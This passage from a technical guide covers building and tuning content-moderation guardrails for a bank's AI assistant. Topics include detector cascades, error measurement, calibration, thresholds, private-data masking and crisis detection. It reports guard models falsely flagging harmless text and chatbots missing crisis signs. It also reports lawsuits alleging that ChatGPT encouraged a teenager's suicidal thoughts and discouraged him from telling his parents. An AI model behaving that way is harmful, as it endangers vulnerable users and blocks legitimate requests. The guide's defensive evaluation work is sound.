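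The second stage cannot catch anything that the first lets through. If the first stage catches 95% of violations and the second recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The first stage's threshold should therefore be low. The resulting false alarms use computing time, but few customers notice them because the second stage clears most of them.

Kramár and colleagues tried a cascade of two detectors. The first scored each prompt against two thresholds, and the cascade let low-scoring prompts through, blocked high-scoring ones and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than either detector alone while sending only 8% of prompts to Gemini, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

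### A detector for the investment advice rule

The bank can choose a detector by answering five questions in order:

| Question | If yes | The investment advice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can a fixed rule decide every case? | Use the fixed rule | No, because permitted and forbidden answers share the same words |
| Does a published guard model give the right verdicts on the bank's own examples? | Use that model | Probably not, because the usual standard accepts advice with a disclaimer |
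| Is the rule settled, with several hundred labelled violations? | Train a small classifier | Not yet, so use a model that reads the policy |
| Must the text stay on the bank's servers? | Choose a model the bank can run itself | Yes, because reviewers and detectors need account data |
| Is the detector too slow or costly for every message? | Put a cheaper detector in front | Yes |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a model that reads the policy under conditions that the rule meets, including a nuanced subject and too few examples to train a good classifier. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents in live use, also limits the choice to models that the developers could run on their own servers.

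The first stage only has to find conversations about investments. A list of words such as "fund", "shares" and "pension" is a reasonable start, but the filter has to check the customer's question as well as the answer. One of the bank's forbidden answers, "People who need their money soon often keep it in cash", contains none of those words, but the customer had asked about buying shares. A small classifier could later replace the list to catch indirect references such as "that thing my brother made money on".

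For the second stage, the bank should ask gpt-oss-safeguard in separate prompts whether the answer steers the customer and whether it is personal. Each prompt contains one definition and its examples, which should fit within 600 tokens. The model also receives the customer's question and any account data. The bank's software then blocks the answer if both verdicts are yes, so the model never has to combine the conditions, the task it did worst on in Zhang and colleagues' test.

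Suppose the first stage costs 0.01p an answer and sends 6% of answers to the second stage, where the two questions together cost 0.5p. The expected cost is 0.01p + 0.06 × 0.5p, or 0.04p an answer. That is £40 a day, compared with £500 for asking both questions about every answer. The other 94% of answers wait only for the first stage.

Before launch, the bank should run this cascade and Bedrock's denied topic on the same labelled answers. If the denied topic does about as well, the bank can avoid running another model. Otherwise, it can train a small classifier on perhaps a thousand of those answers and test whether it does better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The bank should train separate classifiers for steering and personal content, so that it can change how the rule combines the two without retraining.

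## Measuring errors and setting thresholds

To compare Bedrock's denied topic with its own cascade, the bank needs a test set of messages and answers that reviewers have labelled under the written policy. Published scores are a poor substitute because a detector's error rates depend heavily on the text it classifies. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of content moderators, found that one model wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless items in one public collection and 4% of those in another.

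### What goes into the test set

| Part | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of real messages | How often the detector will bother customers |
| Harmful examples for each rule | Incidents, staff playing attackers, language models | The miss rate for that rule |
| Near-miss pairs | Staff write a permitted and a forbidden version of the same text | Whether the detector applies the rule or reacts to certain words |

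A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about ten harmful ones, which is too few to measure how often the detector misses harmful messages. When the sample is used to measure false alarms, reviewers should read every message the detector flags, so that the harmful ones it caught aren't counted as false alarms.

The harmful examples therefore have to come from elsewhere. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) discusses how to test defences against fraudsters who impersonate people on calls, and recommends combining three sources. Reported incidents are realistic but scarce. Trained staff can act out attacks under controlled conditions, though people may behave differently if they know about the test. Language models can write examples in bulk, but these inherit the models' biases. The bank should not rely on messages that its current filter has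 flagged, because these leave out everything the filter misses.

Near-miss pairs test whether a detector can apply the rule. Suppose a customer holds two funds. "Fund A charges less than Fund B" is permitted, but "Fund A charges less than Fund B, so move your money there" is forbidden. A detector that flags both is probably reacting to the subject. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs like these to discourage a detector from relying on vocabulary. The bank should report its results on the pairs separately, because Ho and colleagues warn that deliberately difficult harmless cases can overstate the rate of false alarms for ordinary users.

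Labelling errors limit how accurately any test can measure a detector. If 1% of the items labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%. The bank should also choose its threshold on one half of the test set and measure the errors on the other half, because a threshold that looks best on one set of messages usually does a little worse on the next.

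### How many items are enough

A measured rate is only an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how far off it might be. Suppose the detector flags 100 of 10,000 harmless messages, or 1%. The usual 95% interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* items is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) = 0.01 ± 0.002

The true rate is therefore probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, which means roughly 800 to 1,200 false alarms a day.

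The bank can also rearrange the formula to find how many items it needs for a margin of *m*, which is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*². Measuring a miss rate of about 10% to within two percentage points takes about 864 harmful examples. With 100 examples, the interval would run from 4% to 16%. The bank will not find 864 good examples for every rule, so it has to accept wider intervals for the rarer harms and avoid choosing between detectors based on small differences.

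This formula is unreliable when there are very few errors. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.42% for its guardrail, based on one error in 238 harmless items. An exact calculation gives an interval from 0.01% to 2.3%. On the bank's traffic, that could mean anywhere from 11 to 2,300 false alarms a day.

When a test finds no errors in *n* items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For example, a detector that catches all 30 test messages about suicide might still miss nearly one in ten. All these calculations assume that the items are independent, so 200 messages from one customer should not count as 200 items.

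### Fixed tests and freshly generated ones

A test set becomes less useful as developers tune their products to it or as its items turn up in training data. One remedy is to generate new items regularly. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, September 2026) examined whether this changes the results. It compared chat models' rankings on fixed public tests with their rankings on new prompts, which a language model wrote from sources such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both tests ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders.

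| Fixed tests compared with fresh ones | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Safety, average of all nine fixed tests | −0.016 |
| Safety, only the seven tests of refusal | 0.670 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.649 |
| Giving false answers | 0.567 |

The overall safety ranking from the fixed tests did not predict the ranking from the fresh prompts, mostly because it averaged tests that measured different things. Seven of the nine tests, like the fresh prompts, measured whether a model refused harmful requests, while the other two measured whether its output contained harmful language. Models that refused often did well on the seven and badly on the two, so the differences between models cancelled out in the average. Without those two tests, the fixed and fresh rankings agreed on about five of every six pairs of models.

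Scores changed more than rankings. Llama-3.3-70B was safe on 93.8% of the fixed tests and 51.7% of the fresh prompts. Part of this gap is by design, because Deniz and colleagues selected difficult prompts that models disagreed about. The fresh tests were consistent with each other, with an average τ of about 0.93 across three separately generated safety sets.

The study tested chat models, so its figures may not carry over to guard models, but a detector's overall score could also hide a complete failure on one rule. The bank should keep a fixed test set, because two versions of a detector are comparable only on the same items, and add a fresh set every few months to check that improvements are real. It also needs people to check generated labels. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the fresh safety prompts, and both agreed with the original label on 93.5%. Most of the disagreements concerned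 borderline requests.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The bank's input filter flags 90 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones a day, so its precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%. In general:

precision = π(1 − Miss) / [π(1 − Miss) + (1 − π)FA]

Here π is the base rate, Miss is the miss rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues work through the same figures for a hypothetical fraud defence and show how precision changes:

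| Base rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The third row describes a better detector, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Nearly half of its flags would be correct, and the bank would receive 190 a day instead of 1,089, few enough for staff to read. If the bank instead raised the threshold on its current filter until the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the filter might miss 35% of harmful messages. In that case, it would flag 65 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones a day.

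Tests of real detectors show the same effect. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented references in academic papers. If 2% of references were invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged as invented would be real. The base rate affected the tools' precision, but not which tool had the highest. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can therefore show which detector's flags are more trustworthy, but not whether they are trustworthy enough.

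Checking only the types of messages where harm is more common can also help. If 1% of requests to pay a new recipient involve fraud, about 48% of those the bank's filter flags would be fraudulent.

### Opposite errors in Safety-Flag

Hu converted seven public benchmarks to a common format in which a model either flags an item or does not. The benchmarks cover harmful answers, harmless questions that sound dangerous, immoral actions, attempts to bypass safeguards, unsafe requests, offensive dialogue and hostile statements about groups. Hu took about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, because a model that flags everything would score well on a test with only harmful items. Six general-purpose models and four guard models classified the items. The guard models' results exclude the benchmark on immoral actions, which those models were not designed to detect.

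| Detector | Type | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
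| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The general models made opposite errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged a harmless sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents, while OLMo-2-7B allowed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show whether a model tends to flag harmless text or miss harmful text.

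The guards' false alarm rates were below the general models' average of 32.9% on the same benchmarks, but two guards missed at least a third of the harmful items. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. A general model is sometimes the better choice. Qwen2.5-32B had about as many false alarms as Aegis, a dedicated guard, and about half as many misses.

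These are fairly old and small models, and newer guards can raise more false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), which also tested guard models of its own, ran four public guards on items from 21 benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The bank plans to use gpt-oss-safeguard with its own policy, so its false alarm rate could be quite different, but the bank should not assume the rate will be low.

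Small changes to the instructions also affected the results. Hu asked models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it, then swapped the letters. On the immoral actions, OLMo's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Rewording the instructions had less effect, reversing the direction of error in only one of twelve comparisons. The bank should repeat its measurements after any change to the wording or format of a detector's prompt. Safety-Flag covers only single messages in English, so it does not show whether these detectors make more errors in other languages.

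### Putting a price on the two errors

WildGuard misses far less than Llama Guard 3 but has nearly three times as many false alarms. To choose between them, the bank has to decide how bad each error is. Hu uses this formula:

R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Expected cost per message, where one false alarm costs 1 |
| π | Base rate |
| FA | False-alarm rate |
| Miss | Miss rate |
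| λ | How many false alarms one miss is worth |

The first term is the cost of false alarms on harmless messages, and the second is the cost of missing harmful ones. The table below compares the two guards at a base rate of 1%. Its last column shows the cost of having no filter, where every harmful message gets through and there are no false alarms.

| λ | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
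| 5 | 0.065 | 0.135 | **0.050** |
| 20 | **0.117** | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 0.220 | **0.184** | 0.500 |

The two guards cost the same when WildGuard's extra false alarms exactly offset its fewer misses:

λ = [(1 − π) / π] × (0.131 − 0.048) / (0.345 − 0.109) = [(1 − π) / π] × 0.352

At a base rate of 1%, WildGuard is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about 35 false alarms. At 5%, the figure falls to about 7, because there are more harmful messages to catch. At the bank's 0.1%, it rises to about 351. If a false alarm costs the bank £4 because the customer phones instead, a miss would have to cost over £1,400 to justify WildGuard.

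WildGuard's miss rate may be understated, because its training data overlap with one of the six benchmarks. If the true rate were 15%, the break-even point at a 1% base rate would rise from 35 to 42. The bank should use error rates from its own test set in any case.

The no-filter column is a useful baseline. Hu found that OLMo-2-7B had the lowest average loss of the general models when at most 5% of content was harmful. But if missing harmful content and flagging harmless content count equally, and 5% of content is harmful, the average loss per message is 0.12 with OLMo and 0.05 with no filter. OLMo does better than the other general models mainly because it rarely flags anything.

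λ is the hardest number to choose. It should include losses to customers as well as the bank, and it should differ between rules, because a scam letter is much worse than an insult. It also depends on what the guardrail does. Blocking a harmless message annoys the customer, while adding a helpline number to an answer costs almost nothing. A miss is therefore worth many more false alarms when the response is a helpline number, and the bank can accept more of them.

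### Calibration and what temperature scaling can repair

The bank can choose a detector's threshold based on the costs of errors only if the detector gives each message a well-calibrated score.

All six general models in Safety-Flag were overconfident. Hu grouped their verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps. This measure, called expected calibration error, ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B, an average gap of about 37 percentage points between Llama's confidence and its accuracy. The guards' errors were generally lower, between 0.076 and 0.178.

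Temperature scaling is a correction that makes every score less extreme by the same rule. It raises the odds that a message is harmful to the power 1/*T*. The developer chooses *T*, called the temperature, to best fit a set of labelled examples. If a model is 99% sure that a message is harmful, the odds are 99 to 1. With *T* = 9, the odds become 99^(1/9), or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 62%.

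Hu fitted one temperature for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, with these average results over 20 random splits:

| Model | Temperature | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
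| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The correction made the errors 2.8 to 6 times smaller, but it didn't make any model better at telling harmful content from harmless. A score above 50% stays above 50%, and the ranking of messages by score doesn't change. Llama-3.1-8B therefore still flags 85% of harmless items unless somebody changes its threshold.

A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. One that gave each of the bank's messages a 0.1% chance of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell the harmful ones from the rest.

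A score calibrated on Safety-Flag is also far too high for the bank's live traffic, because half of the test's items are harmful, compared with one in a thousand of the bank's messages. To correct the score, the bank multiplies its odds by the odds of harm in live traffic, which are 1 to 999. A score of 90%, or 9 to 1, becomes 9 to 999, or about 0.9%. This assumes that the harmful and harmless messages in the test resemble those in live traffic. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it leaves a score of 50% unchanged at any temperature.

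### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being harmful, after both corrections. If the bank blocks it, there is a 1 − *p* chance of a false alarm, which costs 1, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If the bank lets it through, the expected cost is λ*p*. Blocking is cheaper when:

λ*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1 / (1 + λ)

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms (λ) | Block when *p* is above |
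|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 35 | 2.8% |
| 99 | 1% |

The base rate does not appear in the rule because a properly calibrated *p* already reflects it. If a miss is as bad as 35 false alarms, a bank should block even a message that is 95% likely to be harmless.

The rule stops being useful for blocking when λ is very high. If a miss were more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be below the bank's base rate of 0.1%, and a detector that could not tell harmful messages from harmless ones would have to block every message. For harms that serious, the bank needs a response that burdens harmless customers less than blocking does.

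A simpler method, which needs no calibration, is to set the threshold by how many false alarms the bank can tolerate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations. The bank could score 10,000 of its own harmless messages and set the threshold so that only the 100 highest scores exceed it. This is also the fairest way to compare detectors, because they all have the same false-alarm rate and differ only in what they miss. But the method ignores the cost of a miss, so the bank should also put the measured miss rate into the cost formula and check whether a stricter or looser threshold would cost less.

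### Sending uncertain cases to people

The bank can also let the software decide the clear cases and send the rest to reviewers. Hu tested this by removing the verdicts in which each model had least confidence and measuring the error rate on those that remained:

| Model | Errors with no review | After review of the least certain 20% | After review of the least certain 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
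| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Human review helped every model, but it helped much less when a model was confident in its mistakes. Even after people had reviewed half of the items, OLMo was still wrong on about a quarter of the rest. Temperature scaling would not help, because it does not change which verdicts are least certain. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers predicted their mistakes better than the confidence they stated on a scale of 1 to 10. The stated confidence is still worth using if a provider does not reveal those probabilities.

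The bank could not review anything like 20% of its messages. At two minutes each, 20,000 messages would take 667 hours a day. It therefore has to choose cases by what a review would save. Suppose a review costs *c*, measured in false alarms, and the reviewer is always right. Review is then worthwhile if it costs less than both blocking the message and letting it through:

*c* / λ < *p* < 1 − *c*

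If a false alarm costs £4, a review £1 and a miss £400, then *c* is 0.25 and λ is 100. The bank should review messages that are between 0.25% and 75% likely to be harmful, block those above this range and let through those below it. If there are too many to review, it should start with those near 1%, the approximate threshold for blocking without review, because reviewing them saves the most. Hu's method would start with messages near 50%, which makes sense only if a false alarm and a miss cost about the same.

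In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was correct. The predictions were based on the language model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had reported being unable to decide. With GPT-4o-mini moderating a set of English texts, the small model sent 148 cases to people, compared with 331 for the best simple rule based on answer probabilities. On a set of short videos the gains were smaller, and there were none for some models.

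Bachar and colleagues also report that the expected cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $132 with the simple rule to $38. Their formula overstates the saving because it leaves the errors that reviewers catch out of the total and then subtracts the cost of those errors as well. If each review and each remaining error counts once, their method costs a little over half as much as the simple rule, but about the same as trusting GPT-4o-mini every time. They assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an error, so reviewing a case saves money only if the verdict is more likely than not to be wrong. The bank has much more to gain because its misses cost far more than its reviews.

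Their language model could also use one of two labels to mark why it was unable to decide, and the bank could copy this. One label means the evidence is unclear, for instance because part of a conversation is missing, and the case goes to a senior reviewer. The other means the policy does not settle the question, and at the bank those cases should go to the rule's owner.

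## Tuning against harm to persons: private data, people in crisis and children

Blocking is often the wrong response to a risk of personal harm. A customer who pastes in a card number still needs an answer, and a customer who writes about suicide urgently needs help. The bank therefore has to choose how the guardrail responds to these risks as carefully as it chooses what the guardrail detects.

### Finding private data

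The simplest way to find private data is with a pattern. For example, a UK National Insurance number has two letters, six digits and another letter. But a pattern matches anything with the right form. A pattern for British bank sort codes, which are three pairs of digits (20-45-11), also matches many dates (05-12-26).

Some numbers end in a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits. Software can repeat this calculation, called a checksum, and discard numbers whose check digit doesn't match. Payment cards use the Luhn algorithm. For an invented card number whose first 15 digits are 1234 5678 9012 345, the software doubles the last of these digits and every second digit to its left, then subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It leaves the other digits unchanged.

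| | Digits | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 1, 3, 5 | 2, 6, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 1 | 32 |
| Left alone | 2, 4, 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 | 26 |

The total is 58. The check digit must bring this to a multiple of 10, so it is 2, and the full number is 1234 5678 9012 3452.

Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this checksum. If 500 customers a day typed a 16-digit parcel number, a pattern alone would flag all 500, and adding the checksum would cut that to about 50. But a detector that requires the checksum will miss any card number with one mistyped digit, which still reveals the other 15 digits.

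Names and addresses have no fixed form, so software finds them with entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text uses the surrounding words to identify which ones refer to a person or a place. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes Bedrock's filter, which combines such a model with patterns that customers write themselves. The filter recognises "Jane Doe Street" as an address, not a person. The model works less well on single words and short phrases, which are common in chat.

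The bank would have to add its own filter for UK sort codes and account numbers, because Bedrock has built-in types for international and US account numbers but not for these. AWS mentions the Luhn check only for Canadian social insurance numbers, so the bank should test whether the card filter also flags parcel numbers.

The documentation gives no miss or false-alarm rates for private data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* reports "up to 88% accuracy", but for harmful images and text. The bank therefore has to put invented names, addresses and numbers in realistic messages and count how many the filter finds. It should also count the messages in which the filter finds every item. If a filter finds 95% of items and its misses are independent, it will find all the items in only 81% of messages that contain four (0.95⁴).

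### Blocking or masking

Until April 2025, Bedrock could only block a user's message that contained private data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) announced an option to mask the data instead. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm Ruth Penrose, the only vet in Ashcombe. Did my £900 payment to Daniel Marsh come from the card ending 3452 or the one ending 7781?"

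| Setting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Block | Nothing, and the customer sees a fixed message |
| Mask | "I'm {NAME}, the only vet in Ashcombe. Did my £900 payment to {NAME} come from the card ending {CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER} or the one ending {CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER}?" |
| Detect only | The full message |

Masking makes the question impossible to answer, because Bedrock's card filter recognises the last four digits even on their own, and the customer is asking about those digits. Masking also makes the two people indistinguishable. AWS's announcement shows numbered tags such as [NAME-1], which would distinguish them, but the documentation shows unnumbered tags, so the bank should check which kind it gets.

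Masking also fails to hide who the customer is. Bedrock does not treat a town name by itself as an address, so it leaves "Ashcombe" in the transcript, and Ashcombe has only one vet. The bank should protect masked transcripts as carefully as any other customer record.

Masking can disable other guardrails too. Bedrock can mask ages, so it would remove "40 years" from "I am 40 years old". The bank's investment advice rule depends on whether an answer fits the customer's circumstances, including age. If a child writes "I'm 13", that may be the only sign that the user is not an adult. The bank should run the investment advice and child safety checks on the original text.

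The bank could reasonably mask passwords, PINs, card security codes and full card numbers in customers' messages, because the assistant never needs them. It can therefore mask every 16-digit number without a checksum test and accept that it will sometimes mask a parcel number. A checksum is more useful where a false alarm would withhold an answer.

The second harm in the bank's register is revealing a customer's address to an abuser. Addresses need different treatment because masking all of them would also hide those of branches. In detect-only mode, Bedrock returns the text it matched, so the bank's software can compare each address with a list of branch addresses and withhold any that aren't on it.

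The filter does not check tool calls or tool results. If a payment history contains a former partner's address, the model receives it unmasked, and the check on the final answer is the only remaining protection. Having the account tool remove addresses before it returns the history would be safer, because the model would not have them to reveal.

Logs can expose the private data that masking is meant to protect. Bedrock's logs keep the original text of both masked and blocked messages, and the details Bedrock returns about each match also contain the original value. A bank that masks card numbers could therefore collect thousands of them in its logs without realising. AWS offers a separate masking tool for logs, which the bank should set up before launch.

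### When a customer is in crisis

A filter that blocks messages about suicide, as Foundry's strictest self-harm setting can, does the most harm to the people it is meant to protect. A customer who sends such a message may be telling somebody for the first time, and may not try again after receiving an error. The bank should let these messages through and restrict the assistant's answers, which must never encourage suicide or describe methods.

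Services can respond with a supportive reply, a helpline number, a transfer to a more capable model or contact with a person. These differ greatly in cost. Suppose 20 of the bank's 100,000 daily messages suggest suicidal thoughts, and a sensitive detector catches 19 of them but also flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag about 519 messages a day. The software can easily add a helpline number to all 519 answers, but a ten-minute call to each customer would take trained staff about 86 hours a day. The bank could match its response to the signs of danger:

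| What the conversation suggests | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Possible distress, such as "I can't carry on like this" from a customer in debt | Answers the question, asks whether the customer is safe and gives a helpline number |
| Suicidal thoughts | Transfers the conversation to a stronger model with instructions that clinicians have approved, gives the helpline number and offers a call from trained staff |
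| Immediate danger | Connects the customer to trained staff at once and gives the emergency number |

The detector needs more than the latest message. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, found that chatbots often missed clear signs of a mental health crisis and were distracted by side issues. The chatbots did well on explicit statements about suicide but not on less direct ones. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, warns in *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* that distress can build up over a conversation.

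Long conversations also weaken a model's own safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. It later announced it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. The bank can depend less on the main model by running a separate detector on the whole conversation, but it should test that detector on long conversations too.

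### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

OpenAI made that admission in the same month that Matthew and Maria Raine sued it over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated their case with similar ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the number of cases at 13, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts it at 12.

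More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced one over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. If that is accurate, a filter for explicit statements about suicide might have flagged little. His lawyers expect the case to join the coordinated proceeding.

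Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. The courts have yet to resolve these allegations, but the lawsuits suggest that a company takes on legal risk when it advertises a safeguard, as well as when the safeguard fails. The bank should not promise customers that its assistant "detects people in crisis" unless it has measured how often the assistant does so.

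### Crisis referrals before and after ChatGPT's teen mode

*ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026) is the most detailed outside measurement of OpenAI's more recent changes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it switches on for users it knows or suspects to be aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. The institute ran about 2,000 prompts on test accounts before the launch and about 2,000 afterwards.

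Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT's responses to those 201 prompts contained:

| Response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
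| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of warranted referrals, although the clinicians judged much of its advice to be sound. The change from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could easily be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, and results varied greatly by topic. The share of responses with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

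ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although none of the 30 warranted one. The institute worries that teenagers who repeatedly receive referrals they don't need may stop reading them. The bank should watch for the same problem if its assistant gives a helpline number in every conversation about debt.

OpenAI disputes the findings. Fried reports in *Not safe for kids* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's larger-scale data, ChatGPT displayed hotline resources to under-18s more often during the period. Both claims could be true, because a count of hotlines displayed includes unnecessary ones and is weak evidence of how many warranted referrals ChatGPT missed. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a miss rate on labelled conversations.

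The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so it cannot attribute the differences to the teen mode. It also did not measure how often its testers agreed. The institute says that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, but that it keeps editorial control.

Some of the failures are easy for a bank to avoid. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's responses to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually about the user's safety, but only 13% did afterwards. In one long conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT prompted the tester to rate the app. It also agreed to delete a tester's account of hearing voices from its memory after the tester claimed it was a joke. When the bank's detector flags a crisis, the software should suspend surveys and product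 offers, and a request to forget the conversation should not clear the flag.

### Finding out who is a child

A service can apply stricter settings to children only if it can identify which users are children. Most services start with age declaration, in which users state their date of birth. This costs little, but children can lie. With age prediction, a model estimates the user's age from behaviour. OpenAI's model uses the account's age, when and how the account is used, conversation topics and the user's stated age. Parental controls let parents link their account to their child's, set limits and receive alerts. On ChatGPT, the teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time.

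When age prediction mistakes a child for an adult, the child loses every protection that depends on age. An adult mistaken for a child loses features and may have to send proof of identity to another company to get them back. Suppose a service has a million users, 5% of them children, and its predictor misses 10% of the children and wrongly flags 2% of the adults. It would leave 5,000 children unprotected and restrict 19,000 adults. The service can reduce the harm to those adults by restricting only a few risky features until it is more certain of a user's age.

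The institute tested age prediction with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to teen mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. OpenAI responded that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which it applies some weaker protections. The test shows that a child who lies about their age can spend a week in the adult version, and that the chatbot can recognise a child's age without triggering teen mode. It was too short to show whether the predictor would eventually have worked.

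### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts can also go wrong in two ways. A missed alert may leave a child in danger, but an alert can create danger if the parent is causing the distress. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A service should therefore be able to alert somebody else, such as a trained counsellor.

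To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Testers played four teenagers who explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The wider tests produced four alerts, all on accounts with long histories of sensitive conversations. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch arrived within an hour, but neither showed when the conversation took place.

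The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of a message. OpenAI says instead that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute found that only some of its new accounts had been linked for longer than that, but it does not report how many. The accounts that did produce alerts had probably been linked for weeks as well, so the tests do not clearly separate the two explanations. A better test would use accounts that had been linked for a month and contained only homework before the first disclosure. Under either explanation, a parent who links an account during a crisis may wrongly assume that alerts are already on.

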